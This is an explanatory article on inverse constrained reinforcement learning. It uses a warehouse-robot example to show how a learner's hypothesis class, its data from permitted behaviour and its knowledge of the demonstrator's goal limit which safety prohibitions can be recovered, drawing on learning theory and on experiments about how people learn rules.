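# How the choice of rule hypothesis class shapes which prohibitions a learner can recover

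## What is a learned prohibition, and what is a hypothesis class?

A prohibition, usually called a constraint in the technical literature, is a rule that marks some states, actions or sequences of them as not allowed, whatever reward they bring. Most machines that obey a prohibition do so because an engineer programmed it in. Researchers in robotics and machine learning also study learners, programs that infer a prohibition from recorded behaviour of people who already obey it. What a learner infers depends on the recordings and on its hypothesis class, the set of rules it can return. The designer fixes this class before any data arrive, so a learner that can only return rectangles will return a rectangle even when the forbidden region is round.

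A warehouse robot will serve as the example throughout. It carries goods between shelves, and the people who used to steer it by remote control kept to three prohibitions that nobody programmed:

- stay at or below 0.5 metres per second whenever a person is within 3 metres;
- keep out of an oddly shaped patch of slippery floor around a leaking machine;
- after touching chemicals, do not enter the food store until washed.

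### Rewards, costs and limits

The usual model of such a machine is the Markov decision process. A state is everything the model records about one moment, here the robot's position, its speed and the distance to the nearest person. An action is what the robot does next, and the state then changes, perhaps partly by chance. A reward is a number assigned to each state and action, for instance a higher number for faster delivery. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone who obeys the prohibition.

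A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost function c, which also gives a number to each state and action, and a limit b. The robot must now maximise reward using only policies that satisfy

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ·c(s₁, a₁) + γ²·c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ b

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the average over the runs the policy might produce, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. The constraint requires the expected total discounted cost to be at most b.

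A limit b on a policy's average cost works like a budget, and an absolute ban, or hard constraint, is the special case where b = 0. If costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if every cost is zero, so the policy may never take an action with a positive cost. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) uses this reading to replace the cost function with a set of forbidden state-action pairs. When b is above zero, the constraint is soft. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a limit of 3 units of energy. Three runs that use 2, 2 and 5 units satisfy the soft constraint because they average 3, but the third run breaks a hard limit of 3 units per run.

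For safety the gap is serious. If the cost is 1 for every forbidden step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, the total is simply the number of breaches, a conversion that *FISAR* (2020) also describes. A limit of b = 2 then lets the robot speed past people twice per run on average. All three warehouse rules are meant as hard ones. (A robot that is moving too fast to stop before the slippery patch has not yet broken the second rule but is bound to; such states, together with the patch, form what control engineers call the backward reachable tube.)

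### From behaviour back to the rule

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner receives demonstrations, the decision process without its cost function and, usually, the reward. It must return a cost function under which the best permitted policy would behave as the demonstrators did. Anwar and colleagues give the example of two bridges to a goal, with a lion on the shorter one. A robot trained on reward alone in a simulator without the lion takes the short bridge, while the expert takes the long one. Because the reward is higher for arriving sooner, the expert's detour is evidence that the short bridge is off limits, but it doesn't show why. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) formalize this inference as a search for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable.

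The assumption of a known reward matters here because, as Gaurav and colleagues observe, it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. A driver who never enters the north aisle may have been told to avoid it, or may have nothing to collect there.

A manager who already knows that the speed limit is 0.5 metres per second should write the rule down rather than have a program learn it. But Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, point out that listing every constraint for every job a robot might do is impractical, and that many constraints hold across jobs, so one learned rule can serve several. Other rules are hard to express as a formula. The field's main survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), gives the example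 of the gap between cars when one merges onto a motorway, which shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. Drivers keep a suitable gap without being able to state it. Similarly, the remote operators know where the wheels slide on the slippery patch, but nobody has surveyed the floor.

Learning a penalty and subtracting it from the reward would be simpler than learning a ban, but a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. The survey gives a small example. A short route earns 10 and a detour earns 9, yet the experts always take the detour. A ban on the short route would explain this, and so would a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the short route's value to 8.5. In another job, the detour earns only 8. A robot that learned the penalty now takes the short route, which is still worth 8.5, while a robot that learned the ban takes the detour.

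### What four classes can express

Scobee and Sastry define their hypothesis class explicitly as a family of subsets of all possible state-action pairs. More often, a designer sets the class by choosing a kind of function to fit. Four kinds are common in the literature, all defined on features, which are measured quantities such as speed or distance to a person. A box sets a lower and an upper limit on each feature and forbids what lies inside. A linear cost multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and forbids totals above a limit. A logical formula joins simple conditions with words like "and", "or", "not" and "until". A neural network computes a cost using many adjustable weights, and the boundary around what it forbids can take almost any shape.

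| Class | Speed limit near people | Oddly shaped patch | Food store after chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Yes: distance up to 3 m, speed above 0.5 m/s | Only a rectangle around or inside it | Only if the state records "contaminated" |
| Linear cost | Not from speed and distance alone; yes with a ready-made feature "fast near a person" | Not from coordinates; yes with one feature per floor cell | Only with a ready-made feature "contaminated and in the store" |
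| Logical formula | Yes | Yes, cell by cell, at the price of a long formula | Yes, directly |
| Neural network | Yes, closely | Yes, closely | Only if its input includes the past |

The class in the linear row is narrow only when the list of features is short. With speed and distance as the only inputs, a linear limit is a straight line on a graph of one against the other, so the robot may go faster the further away the person is. That rule is reasonable, but it is not the warehouse's rule. If the same learner has a separate yes-or-no feature for every cell of the floor, it can forbid any set of cells.

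Three of the four classes fail on the food store for a different reason. Suppose the robot reaches the store's door on Monday after washing and on Tuesday just after handling solvent. On both days it is at the same spot and the same speed, about to roll forward. A rule that depends only on the current state and action must allow the move on both days or forbid it on both, however flexible the rule's shape. Anwar and colleagues can learn any constraint of this memoryless kind, which they call Markovian, but their network could not learn the food store rule. Rewards have the same limitation. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward on the current state.

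One way around this is to add a memory bit to the state, set to 1 when the robot touches chemicals and back to 0 when it washes. Even a box can then represent the rule, but whoever added the bit had already guessed most of the rule. The other way is to assign a cost to the whole run instead of to each step. Liu and colleagues mention transformers, the networks behind language models, as one way to compute such a cost.

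### Counting the rules on a small floor

If a piece of the warehouse floor is divided into a 5 by 5 grid, and each of the 25 cells can be allowed or forbidden independently, there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible forbidden sets. If the learner considers only non-empty rectangles, there are 225. Two of the six vertical grid lines and two of the six horizontal ones fix a rectangle, and there are 15 ways to choose each pair, giving 15 × 15 = 225. The rectangle class contains about one in 149,000 of the sets in the unrestricted class.

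Suppose a demonstrator drives once around the edge of the grid, through all 16 border cells. This refutes every rule that forbids any of those cells. The rules in the class that agree with the data so far make up the *version space*. Nine inner cells remain unvisited, so the unrestricted class still has 2⁹ = 512 candidates and the rectangle class has 36. Of the 512, exactly 256 forbid the centre cell and 256 allow it, so the unrestricted learner has learned nothing about that cell. The same is true of every cell the robot has not visited, however much it drives elsewhere. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) makes the general point that a learner needs some restriction or preference among rules before it can generalise at all.

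Next, an engineer tells each learner that two opposite corners of the inner block are forbidden. The full 3 by 3 block is the only rectangle that contains both corners and touches no border cell, so the rectangle learner has one candidate left. The unrestricted learner still has 128 candidates, and half of them allow the centre.

A rule is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would leave it as the only rule in the version space, or leave only rules equivalent to it. If the whole inner block is forbidden, an obedient driver will never enter it, so driving data alone could not rule out any of the 36 rectangles. The engineer's two labels settled which one was right. The definition allows for equivalent rules because, as Gaurav and colleagues note, multiplying the cost function and the limit by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are allowed. That ambiguity is harmless,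 but others are not. Liu and colleagues, for example, draw three different forbidden regions that explain the same path. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest region that accounts for the behaviour, but that region may not be the true one.

Suppose instead that the real patch is L-shaped and covers five cells, down one side of the inner block and along the bottom. It includes both of the corners that the engineer named, so the rectangle learner returns the full block of nine cells and wrongly forbids four of them. Its intersection over union, the overlap of the learned and true regions divided by their combined area, is 5/9, or about 0.56, where 1 would be perfect. The rectangle class is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the true rule. The data so far don't reveal this, because they leave one candidate, just as they did when the learner was right.

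A learner can sometimes detect that its hypothesis class is wrong. If a demonstrator later drives across one of the four wrongly forbidden cells, no rectangle fits the demonstrations, and the empty version space shows that either the class was wrong or somebody made a mistake. Learners that assign probabilities to rules, and never eliminate one completely, can miss even this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) observes that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm down so that it carries cups close to the table, but the robot cannot represent distance to the table, so an ordinary learner would treat the push as evidence about something else.

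A wide hypothesis class is more likely to contain the true rule, but the learner needs far more data to identify it. With a narrow class, the learner settles on a rule quickly, but it will be the wrong one if the class doesn't contain the true rule. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, find much the same division among existing methods. Methods that assume a structured form for the constraint need little data, while those that fit neural networks are flexible but need much more data and come with few guarantees about how accurately they recover the constraint. Not all of that difference is due to the class, since the data-efficient methods typically also assume that the designer knows the robot's equations of motion.

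Whether a class can express a rule is therefore a separate question from whether the data are enough to identify it. Whether anyone can check the learned rule is a third question. Four numbers describe a rectangle, and a manager can chalk it on the floor to see what it covers. A network with ten thousand weights might trace the slippery patch far better, but the manager would have no comparable way to inspect it.

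### A map of the methods

The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 18 algorithms. Many of them find the best policy under the current constraint, compare its runs with the demonstrations, forbid something that the policy does and the experts do not, and repeat until the runs match the demonstrations. Of the 18, four work with discrete states and actions and 14 with continuous ones. Five assume that actions have deterministic outcomes, six are built for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment, and four deal with several agents.

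The descriptions often reveal the hypothesis class, although it is not one of these headings. Scobee and Sastry's method returns a set of discrete state-action pairs, and the method of Anwar and colleagues returns a neural classifier. Lindner and colleagues treat behavior as safe if its average feature totals are a mixture of the demonstrators' totals, and as forbidden otherwise. Kim and colleagues require the designer to supply a class of candidate constraints and assume that the true one is in it. Liu and Zhu, who also infer the reward, restrict both reward and constraint to linear form, which lets them prove that a single constraint function fits.

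The survey lists ten simulated-robot benchmarks and two highway-driving benchmarks. In all twelve, the hidden constraint is a threshold on one measured quantity, such as a coordinate no lower than −3, a speed of at most 0.5, or a gap of at least 20 metres to other cars. A box could express every one of these rules, although several of the methods tested on the benchmarks use neural networks.

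## What can be learned from examples of only one kind?

A log of the remote operators' driving contains only permitted states. However long the log is, it fits both a rule that forbids nothing and a rule that forbids everything the operators did not do, as well as many rules in between. Unless the learner assumes something about what the operators were trying to achieve, it can choose among these rules only on the basis of its hypothesis class. Some classes do not allow a safe choice even when they contain the true rule, and a fairly simple test distinguishes them from the classes that do.

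### The smallest permitted set

A class is *closed under intersection* if the states shared by any two of its permitted sets always form another permitted set in the class. One example is the class of rules that set a lower and an upper limit on each feature. Each rule permits the states inside a box and forbids everything outside it, the reverse of the obstacle-like boxes described earlier. Two such boxes overlap in another box or not at all, so the class is closed under intersection, provided that the empty set counts as a member.

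Closure under intersection gives the learner a cautious answer. The learner intersects every permitted set in the class that contains the whole log. The result is also in the class, contains the log, and lies inside every other candidate. For boxes, each limit is just the lowest or highest value in the log. The true permitted set is one of the candidates, so the learner never allows anything forbidden and errs only by refusing things that are allowed. This half of the guarantee holds for any number of examples, however the operators chose their routes, as long as the true rule is in the class and no operator broke it.

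The number of examples determines how often the robot refuses something harmless. Suppose there are d features and each example is drawn independently from the states that permitted driving produces. Let e be the largest acceptable share of these states that the learned box wrongly refuses, and δ the acceptable probability that the box exceeds that share. A standard proof follows.

1. The true box has 2d faces. Slide each face inwards until the strip it has swept holds a share e/2d of permitted driving.
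2. If every strip contains at least one example, the learned box reaches into every strip. Whatever it misses then lies within the strips, which together hold at most e.
3. One example misses a given strip with probability 1 − e/2d, so all m examples miss it with probability (1 − e/2d)^m, which is at most exp(−me/2d).
4. The probability that some strip stays empty is therefore at most 2d·exp(−me/2d). This is no more than δ when

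m ≥ (2d/e) · ln(2d/δ)

For a rectangular zone on the floor, d = 2, and with e = δ = 0.05 the formula gives 351 examples. With six features, it gives 1,316. Increasing precision takes many more examples than increasing confidence. For the rectangular zone, cutting δ to 0.01 raises the requirement to 480, while cutting e to 0.01 raises it to 1,753. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent. A robot that records its position ten times a second collects 351 positions in 35 seconds, but nearly all of them are from the same corner of the building. Taking one randomly chosen position from each of 351 separate runs would come much closer to meeting the assumption.

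### Why an obstacle is harder than a fence

Now reverse the rule, so that the robot may go anywhere except one rectangle. On the 5 by 5 grid used earlier, let a driver go once around the edge and then straight down the middle column. Six cells remain unvisited, three on each side of the middle. The obstacle could be the left strip or the right strip. A rectangle that covered both would also cover the middle column, where the driver has just been. Neither permitted set contains the other, and their overlap, which forbids both strips, is not a rule in the class. A learner that must return one rectangle has to guess, and if it guesses "left" it may send the robot through the obstacle on the right. (When the driver had only gone around the edge, the class did offer a safe answer, because the whole unvisited block happened to be a rectangle.)

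More driving does not fix this in general. Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, studied a learner that sees only permitted examples. Whatever the distribution of examples, the learner must never return a set that extends beyond the true one and must, with high probability, miss only a small share of it. He proved that a manageable number of examples suffices if and only if the class is closed under intersection (again counting the empty set) and the logarithm of the number of distinct sets in it grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of a state's description.

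The proof that closure is necessary generalises the two-strip example. Suppose two permitted sets overlap in a region that the class can't describe, and every example falls in that region. Either set could be the true one, so a learner that must never overstep has to return a set inside both. If the tolerance for refusals is tight enough, that set must also cover the whole overlap. It must then be the overlap itself, which the learner can't return because the class can't describe it.

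The condition on size rules out the opposite extreme, the class of all possible sets of cells. This class is also closed under intersection, but its cautious learner forbids every cell missing from the log. For a finite class of N sets, Natarajan's argument shows that (ln N + ln(1/e))/e examples are sufficient, where e is both the tolerated error and the risk of failure. On a floor of 100 by 100 cells with e = 0.05, that is about 400 examples for rectangular zones and about 139,000 for arbitrary sets. These are upper bounds, but arbitrary sets do require far more examples. Even if the robot were equally likely to be in each of the 10,000 cells, it would take about 30,000 recorded positions to visit 95% of them.

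The warehouse's speed rule is like an obstacle because it forbids a box of distances and speeds, closer than 3 metres and faster than 0.5 metres per second. Suppose the learner knows neither number, and the log shows the robot moving at 0.5 metres per second when two metres from a person and at 1.5 when four metres away. The true rule fits this log, but so does "at most 1.5 within 6 metres", which is stricter when the robot is five metres away and laxer when it is two metres away. The learner therefore has no safe way to choose the true rule, even though the narrow class contains it.

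A designer can fix this by narrowing the class further. If the manager fixes the distance at 3 metres, only the speed is unknown, the candidate sets nest inside one another, and the learner returns the highest speed logged within 3 metres of a person. The designer can also widen the class, assuming only that slowing down or moving further away never turns a permitted state into a forbidden one. The possible permitted sets are then all the regions with a staircase-shaped edge, and the overlap of any two such regions is another region of the same kind. The learner permits a state if the log contains one at least as fast and at least as close. With 20 possible distances and 20 possible speeds there are about 138 billion such regions, but by Natarajan's formula 573 examples are enough.

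Reliability here therefore depends on whether the class has a smallest member that fits the log, and a narrower class may lack one even when it contains the true rule. The class of single linear limits with unknown weights lacks one, as the obstacle class does, because two half-planes can overlap in a wedge, which is not a half-plane. The class of all convex regions has one, because the overlap of convex regions is also convex, but it requires more data. To learn a single compact shape for the slippery patch, a designer needs another kind of evidence, such as recorded slips or the drivers' destinations, from which a learner can infer the unsafe routes they passed up.

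Where the class is closed, the designer can also reduce the data needed by choosing the demonstrations. Natarajan proved that every non-empty set in such a class is the smallest one containing some list of its own members, and that this list need be no longer than the base-2 logarithm of the number of sets in the class. A box with any number of features needs only two examples, one state at all the lower limits and one at all the upper limits. An operator who deliberately drives to two opposite corners of the permitted zone therefore teaches the learner as much as hundreds of ordinary runs.

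### Getting there eventually

Under an older, weaker standard, the learner may wrongly permit or prohibit items for a long time, as long as it eventually settles on the right rule. E. Mark Gold introduced this standard in "Language Identification in the Limit" (1967). The learner receives an endless list of permitted items in which every permitted item eventually appears, and it guesses the rule after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

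On a finite floor this is easy, since the list eventually covers every permitted cell. It is harder when there are infinitely many possibilities, such as runs of any length, as there are for learners of temporal formulas. Gold proved that no learner, even with unlimited data, can succeed on a class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. Imagine a class that includes both extremes from the start of this section: the rule "only these runs are allowed" for every finite list of runs, and the rule "every run is allowed". An adversary shows the learner one run repeatedly until the learner guesses that only this run is allowed, as it eventually must, because that could be the truth. The adversary then adds a second run and waits again. By continuing in this way, the adversary can show every possible run and force the learner to keep changing its guess forever.

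In 1980, Dana Angluin characterized exactly which families of sets can be learned from examples of members alone, for families in which a program can decide membership. Each set must have a "telltale", a finite group of its members that no strictly smaller set in the family contains, and a program must be able to list it. Once the learner has seen a set's telltale, it can rule out every stricter rule in the family.

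The class of rules with a single rectangular obstacle passes Angluin's test, even on an endless floor of cells. Each obstacle's telltale is four permitted cells, one touching each side, because any larger rectangle containing the obstacle would also contain at least one of them. A learner can therefore identify the obstacle eventually, but by Natarajan's theorem it cannot be guaranteed to do so safely. It may drive through the real obstacle any number of times before its guess settles. If the class also includes the rule "there is no obstacle", even eventual identification is no longer guaranteed, because on an endless floor some obstacle always fits beyond the cells visited so far.

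*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the forty years of research that grew out of Gold's model. Much of the wider interest in the model came from the study of children, who seem to learn grammar without systematic correction. Many took Gold's theorem as support for innate knowledge of language, though Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what it shows. For a robot, a guarantee of eventual success offers little reassurance when each wrong guess can put it on a slippery floor.

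### Learning when an action is allowed

Planning is a clear example of the cautious method in use. A planning program needs each action's preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action can work. In 2017, Roni Stern and Brendan Juba showed how to learn these from successful plans alone, without trying any action that might fail.

Suppose the warehouse robot's log contains three successful uses of "lift crate". In all three, the gripper was empty, the crate was in reach and the lights were on. The battery was full twice and half full once. The learner keeps every fact that held all three times and drops the battery level. It will refuse to lift crates in the dark, which may be unnecessary, but it will never attempt a lift whose real preconditions are unmet. Those preconditions held in every successful lift, so they must be among the facts the learner kept. This argument assumes that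 preconditions are lists of facts joined by "and". Two such lists combine into a longer list, so the class is closed under intersection. A precondition such as "the lights are on or the camera has night vision" is not in the class.

Twenty yes-or-no facts allow 3²⁰ possible preconditions, about 3.5 billion, because each fact may be required true, required false or irrelevant. Natarajan's formula with e = 0.05 gives 500 as the number of recorded uses of the action after which the robot will probably refuse no more than one legitimate use in twenty. Stern, Juba and their colleagues later extended the approach to conditions on numerical quantities and to actions with random outcomes.

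### Examples of violations only

Sometimes a learner sees only examples of what is forbidden. A safety officer keeps a list of accidents, and a child hears "don't!" far more often than an account of what is allowed. The tightest-box method still works if the box is drawn around the forbidden examples, but it now permits too much instead of too little. The smallest box around the recorded accidents never forbids anything harmless, but it allows every dangerous state outside it.

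Probability theory nevertheless gives a reason to prefer small regions. May (2023) explains it with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, which reviews the philosopher's book on moral learning. A friend picks a die at random from a collection with six to ten sides, rolls it twelve times, and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die produces any particular sequence of them with probability (1/6)¹² and a ten-sided die with probability (1/10)¹², so the sequence is about 459 times as probable with the smaller die. According to the *size principle*, if the examples are random draws from the true set, each set that fits makes n examples probable in proportion to (1/size)ⁿ, so the smallest one's advantage over larger sets grows exponentially with the number of examples.

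Suppose four slips have occurred on the warehouse floor, all within a 2 by 2 block. If slips are equally likely anywhere on the patch, the data are (9/4)⁴ ≈ 26 times as probable under a four-cell patch as under a nine-cell one. A learner that began with equal belief in the two would now assign the four-cell patch a probability of 96%. This result depends on the slips being random draws from the whole patch. If robots only drove through those four cells, slips could not have occurred elsewhere, and the data would not distinguish the two patches. A learner that applied the size principle anyway would become more confident with each slip that the unvisited floor was dry.

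### Do people infer narrow prohibitions?

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued that the size principle explains some of the fine distinctions people draw in moral rules, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it. "Do not cause this outcome" covers fewer cases than "do not cause it or let it happen", so a learner who hears only of people causing the outcome should favour the narrower rule.

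In the experiments summarised in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. Those who had seen people cause an outcome extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent one. To teach the broader rule, the experimenters had to include failures to act among the examples. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that a single violation was enough for participants to infer the narrow rule. The size principle alone does not easily explain this, because if the broad rule covered twice as many cases, one example would favour the narrow rule by only two to one. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to be about acts because most rules they have learned are.

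In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people think a rule applies to one group or to everyone. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 cartoon inhabitants, usually from two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon, or a hat in a repeat of the task. Participants then saw four violations, all by ribbon-wearers from the same group, and judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The experimenters varied the size of the violators' group. If the rule covered everybody, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all four violators to come from a small minority, but not from a large majority.

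| Violators' group, as share of island | Adults who extended the rule to the other group | Prediction of an unbiased Bayesian learner | Prior odds for the broad rule that would produce the adults' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | under 1% | about 243 to 1 |
| 50% | 39% | 6% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 48% | 29% | about 2 to 1 |

The adults' answers shifted in the predicted direction, but they inferred broad prohibitions far more often than the model did. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior belief that rules apply to everyone. The last column, calculated from their formula, suggests that such a prior can't be the whole explanation, because no single prior comes close to fitting all three rows. The adults responded to group size much less than the size principle predicts. They may not have treated the four violators as random draws, and some were probably guessing, since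 12% of trials produced answers that fit none of the expected patterns.

The same team tested 120 children aged five to eight. When the violators came from the 20% group, five- and six-year-olds extended the rule to the other group 66% of the time. Seven- and eight-year-olds did so 38% of the time, which was not clearly different from adults. The younger children's judgments showed no detectable sensitivity to group size, but the rules they stated in their own words showed some.

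There is a separate dispute over whether the narrow reading is right. *Learning social rules* accepts that it makes sense for arbitrary rules, and even for laws, but objects that a learner can also ask what a rule is for and extend it to cases where the same purpose applies, much as legislators close a loophole. May points out that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, which a theory of narrow rules must also explain. He adds that what parents or society call a violation isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. The objection about purpose has some force in the warehouse example. Someone who knows that the four slips happened because a machine leaks oil will look at where the oil flows instead of drawing the tightest rectangle around the accidents.

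People also have to decide about cases that no rule mentions. In the experiments of *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who learned only prohibitions concluded that everything else was permitted, and those who learned only permissions concluded that everything else was forbidden. Participants who learned one rule of each kind tended to assume that other actions were permitted, though less so when an action could do harm. The researchers had predicted the main result by assuming that learners think a teacher chose the examples deliberately. A teacher who lists only what is allowed presumably does so because the list is short. The warehouse operators didn't make their log to teach anyone, so it would be unsafe to draw the same inference from it.

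## What does it add to know that the demonstrator was seeking a goal?

If a learner knows that somebody wanted to reach a place quickly, it can treat a detour as evidence of a prohibition. On the 5 by 5 floor used earlier, one trip around the edge left 512 possible forbidden sets for the unrestricted learner and 36 for the rectangle learner. Suppose the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time, and the operators want as few moves as possible. One operator drives it from the middle of the left edge to the middle of the right edge. The straight line takes four moves, but the operator follows the border, which takes eight. Every route of four or six moves must then contain a forbidden cell, or the operator would have chosen it. Only 317 of the 512 sets and 6 of the 36 rectangles meet this condition. A similar detour from the top edge to the bottom then leaves 241 sets and one rectangle.

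The cells visited on these two trips add nothing new, because the first trip had already shown that the border is permitted, so all the new information comes from knowing the goal. The hypothesis class still matters, though. The only remaining rectangle is the full block of nine cells, but the L-shaped patch of five cells would have caused exactly the same detours. The unrestricted class still contains the L, along with 240 other sets, and no cell is forbidden in all of them.

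*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) distinguishes two families of methods that use this kind of evidence. One searches for more efficient alternatives to what the demonstrator did, and the other looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable.

### What the inference takes for granted

Zhang and colleagues prove the underlying step for short stretches of a route. They start with a demonstrator who has found the best permitted route and replace the next few actions with others. They score the replacement by the reward it collects plus the most that any permitted continuation could still earn. If the total beats the demonstrator's, the replacement must break a rule, because otherwise the demonstrator's route would not have been the best. Without the second part of the score, a learner could wrongly conclude that a dead-end aisle was forbidden, because a robot that turns into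 one may get closer to its goal for a few seconds.

The proof assumes that the learner knows the reward, that the demonstrator is optimal, and that the learner knows how the machine moves.

If the assumed reward is wrong, the learner infers prohibitions that don't exist. For example, when an operator takes a longer aisle only for its smoother floor, the learner may conclude that the shorter aisle is forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) shows that uncertainty about the reward can also prevent the learner from recovering any prohibition. Its learner fully recovered a box-shaped obstacle when the cost had 20 unknown weights, as long as every possible cost penalised distance. When the cost had only two unknown weights but the demonstrator might have liked long routes, the learner could not prove that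 anything was prohibited, because such a demonstrator could have taken the same detours in an empty room.

Small errors in the reward matter too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, robots that followed the learned rule broke the real one more often. Violations per 1,000 steps rose from about 54 to 134 for a simulated running robot and from 15 to 89 for a four-legged one. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well as its value brought violations back down to 51 for the running robot, but only to 67 for the four-legged one.

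A learner that overestimates what the demonstrator could do will mistake inability for obedience. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies demonstrators who are competent but limited by their interface, such as a joystick that switches between modes. If the joystick moves the robot along only one axis at a time, the operator never cuts a corner diagonally, even though no rule forbids it. The learner's model of the robot can also be wrong, but the learner can still identify real violations. Zhang and colleagues had their program learn the robot's motion from permitted demonstrations alone, then checked the "better" alternatives it found against the true rule. In five simulated tasks, between 92% and 100% of these alternatives contained a real violation.

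### Searching for cheaper routes

Chou and colleagues turned the argument into a two-stage algorithm in 2018. They assume that the learner knows the cost function, the start and goal of each trip, and the machine's equations of motion and control limits.

First, the program collects routes that are physically possible, reach the same goal and have a lower cost than the demonstration. There are usually infinitely many, so it takes a sample using a method called hit-and-run. It treats each route as a point in a high-dimensional space, picks a random direction, moves a random distance that way without leaving the set of lower-cost routes, and repeats. In the long run, the sample covers the set evenly.

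Second, it divides the space into cells and gives each cell an unknown value, 1 for forbidden and 0 for permitted. Every cell on a demonstrated route must be 0, and every lower-cost route must contain at least one cell that is 1. An integer program, which searches for whole-number values that meet such conditions, finds a forbidden set that fits. To test whether a cell is certainly forbidden, the program sets it to 0 and searches again. If no solution remains, every set in the version space includes that cell. This takes one search per unvisited cell, which is far less work than listing all the sets.

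A route that costs less than the demonstration shows only that at least one of its cells is forbidden, which is weak evidence when the route is long. If a route has ten cells and its two ends are known to be permitted, it rules out only the sets of prohibitions that permit all eight cells in between, which are 1 in 256 of the sets. If the route differs from a demonstration in just one cell, that cell must be forbidden, which rules out half of the sets. The algorithm therefore keeps most of a demonstration fixed and varies a short piece of it. This is valid when costs add up along the route, since a lower-cost piece then lowers the cost of the whole route. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) addresses the same ambiguity by instead treating the states on a high-reward route as unlabelled, so that some may be permitted and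 others forbidden.

For their test, Chou and colleagues hid a U-shaped forbidden region in a 5 by 5 grid and let the robot move diagonally as well. The demonstrators took the shortest permitted paths. The table shows how many of the 33,554,432 candidate forbidden sets remained possible.

| Evidence | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted routes only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
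| Permitted routes and inferred violations | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells were still unvisited, giving the 256 (2⁸) sets in the first row. The inferred violations reduced these to three, which differ over two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. More demonstrations would not help, because no start and goal have a better route that passes through one of these cells and not the other. The rule is therefore not identifiable, even though it is in the class and the demonstrators are perfect.

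### Only the edge can be proved

On a larger floor, most of a forbidden region stays unproved in this way. Chou and colleagues show that if the machine moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, a learner can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the region's edge.

The proof starts from the fact that each inferred violation shows only that at least one state on a route is forbidden. Suppose every such route through a given state also contains another state that has not been shown to be permitted. A rule that permits the given state and forbids all those others fits everything the learner has seen, so the given state is not proved forbidden. Proving it forbidden therefore requires a lower-cost route on which every other state is known to be permitted, including those just before and after it. On that route, the machine enters the forbidden region in one step and leaves it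 in the next, so it cannot go deeper into the region than Δx.

Suppose the slippery patch is a circle two metres across and the robot drives at up to 1.5 metres per second. If the program models its motion in steps of a tenth of a second, Δx is 15 centimetres, and the provable ring covers at most 28% of the patch. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it covers at most about 3%. In continuous time, only the boundary line is provable. A finer model of the motion makes less of the region provable because a robot that moves in smaller steps has to cross more suspect states to reach the middle.

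Even the ring is only an upper limit on what can be proved forbidden. Where demonstrators minimise distance, nothing can be proved along a long straight wall, because no shorter route enters the wall for a single step. Machines that steer poorly also have fewer alternative routes. Dividing continuous motion into coarse steps can prove that states deeper inside are forbidden, but a step may jump over the cell that was really forbidden, and the learner may then wrongly forbid a harmless neighbour. In tests with a simulated car that could not turn sharply, the program made this error and forbade some floor outside the true region.

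These limits apply when each cell can be forbidden independently. A learner restricted to boxes can infer that the whole interior is forbidden once it has proved that two opposite corners are. The choice of features helps in the same way. In another test by Chou and colleagues, a robot had to cross hilly ground without slipping, and the true rule forbade slopes of 0.05 or more. The learner divided the range of slopes, instead of the map, into steps of 0.005 and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration.

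### Demonstrators who are only fairly good

People rarely take the best route, so Chou and colleagues allow a margin. If the demonstrator's cost c is at most a fraction δ above the best possible, then only routes that cost less than c/(1 + δ) certainly break a rule. For a 60-second trip and a 10% margin, a faster route must take less than 54.5 seconds to be evidence of a rule. With a 50% margin, it must take less than 40 seconds, and there may be no such route even if the rule is real.

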